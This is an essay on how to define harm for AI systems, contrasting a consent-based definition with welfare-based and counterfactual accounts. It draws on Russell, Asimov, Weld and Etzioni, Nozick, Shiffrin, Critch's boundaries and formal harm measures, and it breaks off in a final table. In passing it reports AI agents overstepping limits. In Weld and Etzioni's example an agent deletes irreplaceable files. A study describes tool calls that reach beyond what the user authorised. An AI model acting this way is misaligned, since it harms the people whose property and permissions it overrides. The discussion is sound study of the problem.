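# Defining harm as unconsented change to a person's body, mind or surroundings

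## The proposal and the words it uses

Anyone who wants an AI system to avoid harming people has to decide what counts as harm. On the familiar welfare view, to harm someone is to leave them worse off. On a rival view, based on permission, an act harms a person if and only if it changes their body, mind or surroundings without their consent. The two views often lead to different conclusions. If a doctor cures a patient who had refused treatment, the doctor has harmed the patient on the permission view but not on the welfare view, because the patient ends up better off.

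The permission test came up as a rule for machines in an online discussion in about November 2014. Stuart Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on the website Edge dated 14 November, prompted the discussion. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was worried about machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of badly specified goals. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then a research centre at Oxford, republished the core of his argument. A designer gives the machine a utility function, which is a formula that scores outcomes, and the machine picks the actions with the best expected score. But human values are very hard to specify, so the formula will probably miss some of them. If the formula includes only *k* of the world's *n* variables, the machine will often push the others to extreme values, because doing so doesn't lower its score. A system told to cut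 a household's heating bill, whose formula omits comfort, might let the bedrooms freeze. Russell compared getting "exactly what you ask for, not what you want" to the story of King Midas.

One reader, who said they knew little about AI, asked why a solution would not include some form of a simple rule against doing anything to people or their property without their permission. The reader accepted that some people would think this a poor use of the technology, but argued that it would at least respect the opinions of those who disagreed.

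Russell's problem arises because the machine is free to change anything the designer forgets to mention. A permission rule is appealing because it reverses that default, so the machine may change only what someone has permitted. If the designer forgets a value, the machine becomes somewhat less useful, since it has to ask or abstain, but it is not free to change whatever that value concerns. The designer also does not have to settle what is good for people. Someone who wants her house cleaned daily and someone who wants it left alone can live under the same rule, each granting what she likes.

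In reply, other readers objected that every action affects somebody, that people can permit outcomes they do not want, and that personal and property rights are too loosely specified to prevent bad outcomes even in an economy that moves at human speed. More careful drafting might partly answer the objection about rights. It would help less with people who permit what they do not want, because any rule that defers to permission must allow some of these cases.

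### Asimov's law and the problem of defining harm

The best-known rule against harm by machines is Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. Two further laws, both subordinate to the First, require the robot to obey human orders and to protect itself. According to the *Laws of Robotics* entry in the online *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, Asimov introduced the First Law alone in the story "Liar!" in May 1941 and set out all three in "Runaround" in March 1942.

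The law does not define "injure" or "harm". Tait (2025), in the preprint *Vindicating the Three Laws of Robotics*, describes an extreme case in which this leads to an absurd result. Annoyance is a form of psychological distress, which someone could reasonably classify as harm. Almost anything a robot does may annoy somebody, so a robot that applied this definition might never act. The law also covers inaction, however, and a robot standing idle in a hallway can annoy people too, so arguably it would have no lawful option at all.

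Three decades before, Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, had treated the gap as a research problem in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*. They began with two examples of machines that do as they are told. A construction robot fills a pothole and leaves its steamroller, some tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent, told to bring disk use below 90 per cent, deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. Weld and Etzioni then asked how to define harm formally, how an agent can avoid harmful actions without an impossible amount of computation, what it should do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm, and when it should stop a human from harming herself.

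Their own answer to the first question used two kinds of constraint. The stronger, `dont-disturb`, takes a condition *C* that the agent must never newly violate. Write *W₀* for the state of the world when the agent receives its command and *Wⱼ* for the state after its *j*-th action. A plan satisfies the constraint when, at every step *j* and for every particular thing that *C* could apply to, the following holds:

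> if *C* is true in *W₀*, then *C* is true in *Wⱼ*.

One condition might be that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. An agent that needs disk space considers deleting a paper that has no copy. Its planner checks the deletion and finds that it would violate the condition. The agent can then archive the paper first, or drop the deletion and look for another way to free the space. If there is no other way, it refuses the request. The agent doesn't have to repair violations that existed at the start. If the condition is that certain files stay private and one of them was already public, the agent may leave it public.

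The weaker constraint, `restore`, lets the agent disturb things while it works, as long as it puts them back by the end, for example by closing the drawers and hanging up the phone. The agent can leave something out of place if the user's goal requires it.

This already defines harm as change. The test is whether a condition that held at the start has stopped holding, so nobody has to work out whether the user's life went better or worse. The starting state is the baseline, the state one compares with the result of an act to tell whether something changed. However, the scheme does not account for consent. A `dont-disturb` constraint overrides direct orders, so the owner of the files cannot lift it by telling the agent to go ahead. A `restore` constraint does yield to an order, but the order comes from whoever is using the machine, who may not own the drawer.

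Weld and Etzioni did not claim that their formalization was the right one, and they stated its assumptions openly. The agent knows the initial state completely and correctly, its actions have fully predictable effects, and nothing else in the world causes any change. Under these assumptions, there is never any doubt about which changes the agent caused. When rejecting another method, they also remarked that an agent hand-built to be safe would need rebuilding for every user with a different notion of harm. A consent clause is one way to avoid this, because the rule stays the same for every user and only the permissions differ.

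### The bare definition

The 2014 suggestion was a rule of conduct. Turned into a definition of harm, and with its terms widened a little, it becomes what the following discussion will call the bare definition:

> An act harms a person if and only if it changes their body, mind or surroundings and they have not consented to it.

For an act *a* and a person *p*, the same thing in symbols is:

> Harm(*a*, *p*) ⟺ [Body(*a*, *p*) ∨ Mind(*a*, *p*) ∨ Surroundings(*a*, *p*)] ∧ ¬Consent(*p*, *a*)

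Body(*a*, *p*) means that act *a* changes person *p*'s body, and the other two terms mean the same for the person's mind and surroundings. The sign ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⟺ means "if and only if". The definition has three parts: a change, a place where the change occurs, and the absence of consent.

Whether something has changed depends on what it is compared with, and the definition does not specify a comparison. Suppose a robot shuts a window as the evening cools. The room is as warm as it was an hour ago, but warmer than it would have been had the robot done nothing. Weld and Etzioni measured change against the past. In everyday life, people often judge what somebody did to somebody else by comparing the result with what would otherwise have happened.

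The definition covers changes to a person's body, mind or surroundings, whereas the 2014 question was about people and their property. Naming the mind makes explicit that a change in what someone believes or feels can count. Replacing property with surroundings has a larger effect. Property is a legal category, and the law usually determines who owns a thing. Surroundings include a rented room, a shared kitchen, the noise in the street and perhaps the air, and several people can have the same surroundings.

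The last part of the definition is the absence of consent, which a person does not give merely by failing to refuse. A sleeping woman has neither agreed to anything nor refused anything, so under the bare definition any change to her is a harm.

The formula omits several things that people ordinarily consider when they talk about harm: whether the change is good or bad for the person, what the agent intended, and how large the change is. A smudge on a window and a broken leg both satisfy it, unless someone adds a minimum size. The "if and only if" also commits a defender to two claims, and a convincing counterexample to either would refute the definition. The first is that every unconsented change to a person's body, mind or surroundings is a harm. The second is that nothing else is a harm, so no act can harm a person who agreed to it, or one whom it leaves entirely unchanged.

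### Harming, wronging and consenting

Philosophers commonly distinguish harming a person from wronging them. To wrong someone is to breach a duty to them, which can happen without leaving them worse off. If a neighbour takes a bicycle from an open shed, rides it for an hour and returns it undamaged before the owner notices, the neighbour has wronged the owner, even though she has lost nothing she will miss. A person can also be left worse off without being wronged. If a baker opens a better shop across the street from an old one and takes half its customers, the old baker is much worse off, but on most views nobody has wronged him.

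The bare definition does not preserve this distinction between harming people and wronging them. Borrowing the bicycle counts as a harm because it changed the owner's surroundings for an hour without her consent. The new bakery may also count as a harm, if the street is part of the old baker's surroundings. The definition uses consent, which normally helps to decide whether somebody has wronged somebody, to decide whether there was a harm at all. A critic can therefore accept the 2014 rule that machines should ask first, because acting without permission wrongs people, and still reject the definition, because calling every such act a harm makes a useful word less precise.

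The label probably matters little to an engineer if the machine simply has to refrain from every act the definition covers, since either label rules out the same acts. It matters more when the machine has to choose between two such acts, because it then needs a way to determine which is worse. Lack of consent doesn't provide one, since it applies equally to a smudge and a broken leg.

Consent is permission that makes allowable an act that would otherwise breach a claim held by the person giving it. It separates a guest from a trespasser and an operation from an assault. The scalpel may move identically in an operation and an assault, but in the operation the patient has released the surgeon from a duty the surgeon would otherwise owe her. The power to consent belongs to the person who holds the claim, and it normally works only when she has the capacity to decide, knows enough about what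 she is agreeing to, and is free of coercion.

Consenting to something is different from wanting it. A person can want a visit without having invited the visitor, or agree to a tedious medical test she would rather avoid. Consent also doesn't change the physical facts. A patient who agreed to an operation still has a wound, and in ordinary speech one can say that the surgeon injured her permissibly, for her benefit. The bare definition rules out that description, because once she has validly agreed to the incision, it doesn't count as a harm to her of any kind.

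### Ruth and the robot

A home-care robot looks after a woman named Ruth, who shares her kitchen with her brother. One morning it gives her an injection, rearranges the kitchen, and reads her mood from her face before choosing its words.

The injection changes Ruth's body, because a needle breaks the skin and a drug enters the blood. Under the definition, the robot has not harmed her if she agreed, even if her arm aches all afternoon, but it has harmed her if she did not agree, even if the drug saves her life. The word "it" at the end of the definition is ambiguous. Ruth may have agreed to the injection without knowing that the drug would make her drowsy. If "it" refers to the act, her agreement covers the drowsiness, but if "it" refers to the change, her agreement may not. A machine working from the definition alone would need some way to determine the scope of a consent, which is the acts,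 purposes, conditions and time it covers.

The definition applies to one person at a time, so the same act can harm one person and not another. Suppose Ruth asks for the kitchen she shares with her brother to be rearranged, and nobody consults him. The change harms him but not Ruth, even if he finds the new arrangement easier to use. The definition has no provision for Ruth to consent on his behalf, or for her wishes about her own kitchen to outweigh his.

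The third act has two parts: the robot reads her face, then speaks to her. Its camera collects light that was leaving her face anyway, so if she does not notice, the reading changes nothing in her body, mind or surroundings. Under the proposed definition, the reading is therefore not a harm, even if she has expressly forbidden it. But words she hears and understands alter her mind at least slightly, so the robot needs her consent to talk to her at all. She has presumably given general consent by living with a machine that talks. It is far less clear whether she has also agreed to words chosen to suit a mood she did not know the robot had detected.

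People disagree with each of these verdicts. Some would judge the injection by whether it left Ruth better off, and others would count both damage and consent. It is also debatable whose permission is needed to change a shared room, and whether a machine may study a face or steer a conversation without being asked. All the verdicts depend on what counts as permission, which is hardest to say when Ruth is unable to give it or when the robot has influenced her to give it.

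## The case for defining harm as unconsented change

Suppose Ruth's doctor has told her to eat less salt, and the robot has to decide whether to move the salt to a shelf she can't reach. On a welfare account, the robot needs to know whether this would leave her better off. She might live longer, but she would enjoy her dinners less and might resent the interference. To weigh these, the robot needs a theory of what makes a life go well, and philosophers have never agreed on one. Under the bare definition, it only needs to recognise that moving the salt changes Ruth's surroundings and find out whether she consents.

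The rule also suits people who disagree about what is good. Ruth's neighbour, who has the same illness, can ask his robot to lock the salt away. A designer who built a theory of the good into the robots would impose it on both of them.

The definition still depends on some theory, because someone has to say when a person is capable of consenting, how much she needs to know, and what counts as pressure. A defender can reply that these questions concern how she decides, not what she ought to decide, and that hospital staff answer them every day for patients whose values they don't share. That seems right for most adults. It is less convincing when a doctor doubts a patient's capacity mainly because her choice looks foolish, since the doctor is then relying on a view of what is good for the patient.

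Forced benefits give the definition its strongest intuitive support. Suppose the neighbour slips a safe and effective antidepressant into Ruth's tea. Her mood lifts, and she never learns why. Most people would object, even though she feels better. A welfare theorist can say that Ruth still lost something, because control over one's own mind is part of a good life. But on that view, a good enough drug would outweigh the loss. Under the bare definition, the neighbour harms Ruth however well the drug works, which fits the thought that his mistake was taking a decision that belonged to her, not miscalculating her welfare.

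But a critic can say, as with the borrowed bicycle, that the neighbour wronged Ruth without harming her, so the example supports a rule of conduct more clearly than a definition of harm. The philosophers Robert Nozick and Seana Shiffrin give a defender of the definition some help with the two halves of this problem.

### Rights as boundaries

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, pictured each person as having a line around them in "moral space". In his fourth chapter he asked what others may do at that line. They may cross it if the person consents. He gave consent more power than John Locke had. Locke held that nobody can authorise another person to kill him, because nobody has the right to take his own life. Nozick held that a person may permit others to do anything at all to him, unless he owes it to some third party not to. (He also asked when someone may cross the line and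 pay compensation afterwards, which matters mostly for risky acts.)

The line limits what each agent may do, rather than setting a goal of minimizing crossings. An agent with that goal could cross one person's line to prevent someone else from crossing five, which Nozick's view forbids. He called such limits side constraints and based them on Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means, so nobody may sacrifice them for other purposes without their consent.

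The consent clause of the bare definition is very close to this, but the rest of the definition differs. For Nozick, crossing the line violates a right, and he did not need to claim that it also harms the person. The line also follows people's rights, which cover much less than everything that affects them. In a later chapter he imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will change all four lives, but none of the men is entitled to a vote on it. The bare definition has trouble with this case. Even if the suitors agreed to hear an answer when they proposed, a rejected suitor's mother may grieve at the news. Her mind would then have changed without her consent, and the definition implies that the woman who rejected her son harmed her.

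Nozick's picture explains well why consent matters, but a defender who borrows it also needs a theory of rights to determine which changes require consent. Much of the appeal of the bare definition was that "body, mind or surroundings" seemed to determine this without such a theory.

### Harm as a conflict with the will

Shiffrin (1999), a philosopher and legal theorist, approaches the question through wrongful life suits in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*. In these suits, a child seeks damages for burdens that result from his own creation, typically a congenital disability. If he could not have existed without the disability, there is no healthier life he would otherwise have led, so a definition of harm as being worse off has nothing to compare his life with.

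Her own account of harm requires no comparison. She argued that harm involves conditions that open a serious gap between a person's will and their experience or circumstances. The person is reasonably alienated from these conditions, or the conditions conflict strongly with what the person would rationally will. She counted pain as a harm because a person cannot help attending to it and can only endure it.

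Shiffrin gives an example of a forced benefit. A rich man wants to give money to the people of a neighbouring island, but he can't visit or communicate with them. He flies over and drops cubes of gold worth millions of dollars each. He takes care not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold and may well be better off overall. Shiffrin holds that he was still harmed and has a complaint against the donor, who imposed the risk without asking.

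She did not require consent in every case. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to save his life, but a surgeon may not break it to give him an exceptional memory, even if he would gain more from the memory than he lost by the injury. The rescuer prevents a greater harm, whereas the memory is what she called a pure benefit, a good that neither removes nor prevents a harm. In a second article, *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (2012), she objected to the standard models that treat harm and benefit as mirror images, because preventing harm seems to matter more morally than providing a comparable benefit.

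Of the two philosophers, Shiffrin comes closer to the bare definition's claim about harm. She ties harm to the will, and she lets a person be harmed by something that improves her life overall. But a conflict with someone's will is different from a lack of consent. The owner of the borrowed bicycle never agreed to the loan, but nothing in her life seriously conflicted with her will, so on Shiffrin's account she probably suffered no harm. Conversely, a patient who agreed to an operation may still have to endure pain afterwards. The words "reasonably" and "rationally" also bring in a standard other than the person's own say-so, which the bare definition was meant to avoid. However, Shiffrin can explain why the rescuer may act and the memory surgeon may not, while the bare definition classes both as harming an unconscious man without distinguishing between them.

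### A boundary defined by information

Nozick left it to a theory of rights to determine where the line falls. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has tried to define a boundary without relying on rights or preferences. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) defines a boundary as a layer that separates a living system from its environment, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard or a national border. He does not count every social norm as a boundary. The layer is supposed to exist whether or not the system inside has an opinion about it.

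Part of Critch's reasoning comes from bargaining theory. What two people agree to depends on what each would have if the talks failed, which economists call the disagreement point. This fallback is fixed only if something protects it from the negotiation. For many people, that protection is a home they can return to. If the other party can follow someone home and threaten her there, refusing does little to protect her. A defender of the permission view can go further than Critch did and argue that consent means something only when the person could have refused, so some boundaries have to be secure before anyone asks permission to cross them.

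The mathematics is in Critch (2022), *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He begins with the complete state of the world, which changes in discrete steps, each depending only on the one before. He then splits that state into four parts. For Ruth they would be roughly these:

- *V*, the viscera, is everything inside, including her organs and her thoughts.
- *A*, the active boundary, consists of the features that the inside mostly controls, such as her speech and the movements of her hands.
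- *P*, the passive boundary, consists of the features that the outside mostly controls, such as the light on her retinas and the pressure on her skin.
- *E*, the environment, is everything else.

The four parts have to account for the whole world without counting anything twice, though they need not be separate regions of space. Influence should travel inward through *P* and outward through *A*. If Ruth hears a knock, the sound reaches her ears, which affect her brain, which moves her hand to open the door. In a perfect boundary, the environment never directly affects her viscera or her actions.

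Real boundaries are imperfect, so Critch measures the leak. He calls the inward leak infiltration:

> Infil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ) )

Here φ is a probability distribution over possible histories of the world, and *t* is the time step. Mut(X; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning Y reduces one's uncertainty about X when one already knows Z. It is zero exactly when Y adds nothing to what Z reveals about X. Agg combines the values from all the time steps into one number, such as their average or maximum. The formula measures how much better an observer who already knew everything about Ruth's inside, actions and senses could predict her next state by also looking at the world around her. A matching formula measures exfiltration, the leak outward, which is relevant to privacy.

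Suppose a coin toss determines whether a blade is in position to enter Ruth's arm, and nothing in her body, actions or senses indicates whether it is there. Let *Eₜ* be 1 if the blade is there and 0 if not. Let *Vₜ₊₁* be 1 if the blade has cut the muscle a moment later and 0 if not. Her actions stay the same either way. She may be wearing a guard on her arm.

| Guard | Uncertainty about the cut | Uncertainty left once *Eₜ* is known | Infiltration |
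|---|---|---|---|
| Always stops the blade | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Stops it half the time | 0.811 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.311 bits |
| No guard | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In the middle row, the chance of a cut is one in four, which gives an uncertainty of 0.811 bits. If the observer learns that there is no blade, no uncertainty remains. If she learns that there is one, the guard makes a cut an even chance, so one bit remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, and the infiltration is the difference between 0.811 and 0.5, or 0.311 bits.

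These figures are for a single step. If the blade appears in one step out of ten and nothing leaks in the other nine, the maximum without a guard is 1 bit but the average is 0.1. One stabbing would barely change an average taken over a lifetime. Critch left the choice of Agg open, but it matters a great deal for a safety rule.

The formula's result also depends on what Ruth knows. If somebody tells her the result of the toss beforehand, the information is already in her mind, which is part of *Vₜ*. The environment then adds no further information, so the infiltration is zero, even though the blade cuts her just as deeply. This is true whether her surgeon or an attacker tells her. The formula measures influence that her own state does not already predict, which is different from both damage and lack of permission.

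Estimating this quantity for a real person would be much harder. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) uses the same quantity to test a related idea from the neuroscientist Karl Friston on simulated chemical spots that grow and divide. The estimation method could not handle the full chemical fields, because such methods get sharply worse as the number of variables grows, so the study used a summary of the flow across each spot's edge. Critch's definition would involve far more variables, because they describe everything in the world. People also move, so no fixed set of physical variables can serve as their boundary for long. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) considers this problem solvable by looking for features that stay constant while the agent moves, but notes that all real boundaries leak. An AI system would therefore have to use a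 simplified model of a person and tolerate some infiltration.

### Boundaries as a standard of safety

Others took up the idea as a possible rule for AI systems. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Lakin, 2023) proposed defining a boundary violation as infiltration across a human being's boundary. (A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off an inside from an outside, which is roughly what *A* and *P* do together.) *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (Lakin, 2024) argued that much of what people mean by an agent's safety might be keeping its boundary intact. One can respect a bacterium by leaving its membrane alone, without considering what it prefers. Lakin presented this as a minimum and did not claim it would make anyone's life go well.

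David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, had similar hopes. In a January 2023 remark included in Lakin (2023), *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he described defending the boundaries of sentient beings as much less ambitious than giving a machine "human values". This applies the argument from disagreement to engineering. In an exchange with Lakin, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he said his ultimate goal was to formalise injunctions against "doing harm, disrespecting autonomy" and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. He took these three categories from the philosopher Garrett Cullity.

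Davidad hoped that one piece of mathematics would help to express all three injunctions, but he listed harm and disrespect for autonomy as separate things to avoid. This counts against the bare definition, which treats them as the same thing. He also agreed that boundaries would not cover everything, and that a designer would have to specify needs such as clean air and water separately.

By late January 2024 he had also defined more exactly what it means to pierce a boundary. His definition uses a simplified model of a person in which outside influence arrives only through the usual channels. An act pierces the boundary if doing it, rather than not doing it, makes this model predict worse than a version in which influence can cross anywhere. This improves on the infiltration formula in one respect, because it takes into account what difference the act made. A commenter on Lakin's post had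 listed seven test cases, and davidad answered each. The last column shows the result of applying the bare definition.

| Act | Does it pierce the boundary? | Is it a harm under the bare definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Yes, without consent |
| Destroying all her food sources | Almost surely not | Yes, if they are part of her surroundings |
| Withholding a cure | Definitely not | No, if nothing changes |
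| Enclosing her house in concrete while she is inside | Probably | Yes |
| Giving her food she would have bought | Probably not | Not if she accepts it |
| Offering a bad trade she will accept because of an ad she just saw | Definitely not | Not if her acceptance is valid |
| Showing her that ad | Maybe | Yes, without consent |

The two tests differ most over speech. For davidad, ordinary speech arrives through the senses, which is how influence is supposed to reach a person, so it pierces no boundary unless it is damaging or far outside the normal range. This seems more sensible than requiring consent for every remark. But ordinary manipulation also arrives through the senses, and he called advertising a weak point of the whole concept. A worse problem is that his test would allow someone to destroy a person's food, which could kill her, unless a separate rule about food prevented it. The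 bare definition counts this as harm, but only because "surroundings" is so broad.

Another comment on the same post challenges the claim that boundaries need no reference to preferences. A cell generally lets viruses in through its membrane, as it does nutrients, and people let in swindlers in much the same way. Calling the virus an intruder but not the nutrient seems to require some idea of what the cell wants or what is good for it.

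### The surgeon and the missing protocols

None of these definitions mentions permission. Suppose a patient agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour, but she doesn't know exactly when or where the blade will go in. The blade affects her tissue directly, in a way that her state beforehand does not fully predict. Infiltration is therefore above zero, and it would be the same if an attacker had made the identical cut without her consent. Davidad gave this example in the exchange with Lakin, and said that without some further device, the patient could not stop an overzealous boundary-protector from blocking the operation.

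Nozick's distinction between constraints and goals removes part of this problem. An AI system with the goal of protecting people's boundaries would stop a human surgeon from operating, but a system that is only constrained not to cross boundaries itself would have no reason to interfere. A robot surgeon under that constraint still could not operate on a willing patient, so the rule needs a consent clause whether it is a constraint or a goal.

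In the discussion under Lakin's compilation, one reader gave the surgeon as an example of someone who crosses a boundary ethically. The reply was that there is no conflict if the patient has consented, although consent does not always cancel a violation. This answer is reasonable in ordinary language, but it relies on consent, which is not part of the mathematics.

Davidad had in mind a "boundary protocol", a procedure that makes crossing a boundary legitimate. The word "protocol" goes back to Critch's first post, where the protocol for a man who wants to hug his boss is to ask permission. Critch came closest to formalizing the idea in an example with two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey. In his terms, an organism's decision rule gives the probabilities of its viscera and actions at the next moment, based on its current viscera, actions and perceptions. Alex opens its membrane to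 exchange DNA. If Bailey's decision rule keeps running and leads Bailey to open its membrane too, DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it.

The patient's signature on a consent form fits this pattern because her own decision rule produced it. But she can't decide anything under anaesthetic, so her earlier decision has to stand in for a present one. Her signature also has to permit this surgeon to operate on this tumour, and perhaps to treat a complication nobody foresaw, without permitting a medical student to practise on her. The test doesn't exclude trickery either, since a person who opens the door to a swindler also acts on her own decision rule. A full protocol would have to specify which crossings each of a person's decisions permits and which decisions don't count.

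In February 2024 davidad said that Critch's full vision of boundary protocols would be strictly better than his own use of boundaries if it worked out, but that he could not yet see how to fill in the mathematical details. He was also dissatisfied with the underlying formalism, which assumes one global clock. He preferred to order events by which ones could cause which others.

Later work does not seem to have filled the gap. The nearest results from 2026 concern permissions for software. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes ConLeash, a system that checks whether an AI assistant's tool use goes beyond what the user has authorised. If the user has allowed access to one project folder, for example, ConLeash flags a tool call that reaches outside it. The researchers replayed 50 sessions in which they had identified 291 such crossings, and ConLeash detected 278 of them (95.5 per cent). An alternative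 called Auto mode, which approves operations that a model considers safe in themselves, silently approved 285. The researchers labelled the crossings using their own definition of a boundary, which they also designed ConLeash to track, so the comparison favours their system. But the result still shows that judging whether an act is risky is a poor substitute for tracking what someone has agreed to.

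A folder has a name and a definite edge, which makes this much easier than the surgeon's case. But *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) finds that even in software, many current consent mechanisms rest on assumptions that suit AI agents badly. If a user withdraws consent, another agent may keep acting as though she had not. The paper also leaves open whose consent should govern effects on bystanders, who never dealt with the agent. Ruth's brother is in that position when she tells the robot to rearrange their kitchen.

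## The case for defining harm as being made worse off

Suppose Ruth agrees to a hip operation after her surgeon warns her that it occasionally damages a nerve. The surgeon works carefully but damages the nerve, and Ruth can no longer walk unaided. Under the bare definition, the damage was not a harm if her consent covered it. On a welfare account, the operation harmed Ruth because it left her worse off, and her consent explains why she has no complaint against the surgeon.

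The permission view has trouble describing the risks Ruth was warned about. She needed to know what might go wrong in order to decide, and most people would naturally call those outcomes possible harms. Under the bare definition, a form that listed them as possible harms would become false as soon as she signed it. A defender could call them "damage" instead, but would then have to explain what damage is, which is most of what a welfare theorist is trying to do.

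It also seems possible to harm living things that cannot give permission. *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, by McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, starts from the observation that people, like other living things, are vulnerable to harm. On their account, roughly, harm requires bodily damage or surroundings that impair an organism's capacities to meet its needs. Drought can therefore harm a tree, but shock at somebody's opinion does not in itself harm a person. The bare definition of harm as unconsented change counts the shock, since it changes a mind. McLeod and colleagues add that a manipulative person can fake offence more easily than harm, which would matter for a machine that relies on what people tell it.

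Rival theories of welfare often agree about what makes a life go badly, which partly answers the previous objection that philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Classical utilitarians judge a life by its experiences and preference utilitarians by whether the person's desires are satisfied, but The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* finds that they agree about a very wide range of harmful conduct. A robot that can't tell whether Ruth is better off without salt can still be fairly sure that a damaged nerve makes her worse off.

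### Setbacks and wrongs

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two senses of harm in a four-volume work on what the state may make criminal, and summarised his account in the third volume, *Harm to Self* (Feinberg, 1986). In one sense, a harm is a setback to an interest, meaning something in which a person has a stake, such as her health or savings. Nobody has to be at fault for this kind of harm to occur, and Feinberg noted in an earlier essay that an earthquake can cause enormous harm in this ordinary sense. In the other sense, to harm a person is to wrong her by violating her rights.

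Feinberg thought that wrongs without setbacks were rare and that setbacks without wrongs were more common, such as those a person consents to. He relied on an old legal maxim, *Volenti*, that a person cannot be wronged by something she consents to. Consent therefore removes the wrong but leaves the setback. Ruth's surgeon did not violate her rights, but her interest in walking has still suffered.

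For the criminal law, Feinberg used a narrower sense that covers only the overlap:

> Harm, in the narrow sense = a setback to a person's interests that also wrongs that person

Feinberg's definition looks similar to the bare definition, since valid consent prevents an act from counting as harm under either. But Feinberg requires a setback, not just a change. He also kept a broader sense of harm, which the bare definition lacks, so he could still say that a consented operation had gone badly for the patient.

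### What would have happened otherwise

Welfare accounts usually use what would have happened without the act as their baseline. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes the resulting view, the counterfactual comparative account, as the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an event or action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred.

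Besides Shiffrin's wrongful life cases, this account has difficulty with pre-emption, in which one cause produces a bad outcome before another can. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The comparative account therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him. That seems wrong, and the same reasoning implies that a murderer does not harm a victim whom someone else was about to murder.

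### Two definitions for machines

Both of these 2022 papers turn the comparison into mathematics that a machine could use. Richens and colleagues measure an act against a default action, such as giving no treatment. Write *a* for the act, *x* for the circumstances, *y* for what happened and *ā* for the default action. *U* is the person's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for her, and *y\** is an outcome that might have followed from the default. The harm is:

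> h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

For every possible *y\**, the formula takes the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, or zero if she would not have been, and multiplies it by the probability of *y\** given what actually happened. The harm *h* is the sum of these products. To estimate the harm in advance, the machine averages *h* over the possible outcomes of its act. It can then choose the act with the highest expected value of *U* − λ*h*, where a larger λ gives more weight to avoiding harm.

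Richens and colleagues illustrate the point with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both have a survival rate of 80 per cent. But half of the patients killed by Treatment 2 would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while that of Treatment 1 is zero. A machine that ranked treatments only by survival rate would rank the two equally, although doctors favour Treatment 1.

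Aversion to harm is also different from caution. In another example, an AI system manages Alice's investment and can make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. A system designed to avoid variation in her returns never makes this trade, because the trade doesn't reduce the variation. It may cancel the investment instead. A system designed to avoid causing harm never reduces her expected return.

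The paper's most realistic test concerned aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The researchers used a model, fitted to randomised trial results, that predicts how much a given daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms. The default dose was zero. A dose of 19.3 mg a day had the best average effect, and setting λ to 100 lowered the preferred dose to 17.3 mg. The researchers also found that a dose below 19.3 mg could cut expected harm by 90 per cent while giving up 2 per cent of the benefit.

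These are calculations from a model, since nobody treated patients at the recommended doses. Utility included only the reduction in symptoms, so "harm" here means that a patient's symptoms would have improved more without the drug, and side effects don't count. Trial data alone cannot supply the causal model the calculation needs, because no patient both takes a dose and goes without it.

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. This is a level of wellbeing below which an outcome can count as a harm. On their definition, an act harms a person when two conditions hold:

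- The outcome is worse for her than the default utility.
- The act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

Beckers and colleagues use a test of causation that can hold some facts fixed while varying the act. In Batman's case, it holds fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, since he was already dead. With that fact fixed, he would have lived if he had not had the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. Richens and colleagues can get the same result with a more elaborate formula that follows particular causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues object that this formula gives the modeller too much freedom to choose the paths.

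The default utility also helps to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. A waiter who gets no tip would have been better off with one. Beckers and colleagues say that the diner harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not one in a European country where nobody expects a tip. They regard this flexibility as an advantage. It is also a drawback, because someone has to decide what the waiter may reasonably expect, and this looks much like deciding what he is owed. Welfare accounts therefore still require moral judgments to set the default.

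In later work, which began as a conference paper, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measured the size of a harm. Let *d* be the default utility, u(*o*) the utility of the actual outcome and u(*o′*) that of the better outcome under some alternative. The harm is the largest value, over all the alternatives, of:

> max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

They applied this to the two treatments, taking a cure as the default. The table compares the results. The 46 per cent figure follows from their method and their assumption that the effects of the three options are independent, but it is not in their paper.

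| Option | Patients who survive | Harm compared with no treatment | Harm compared with every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
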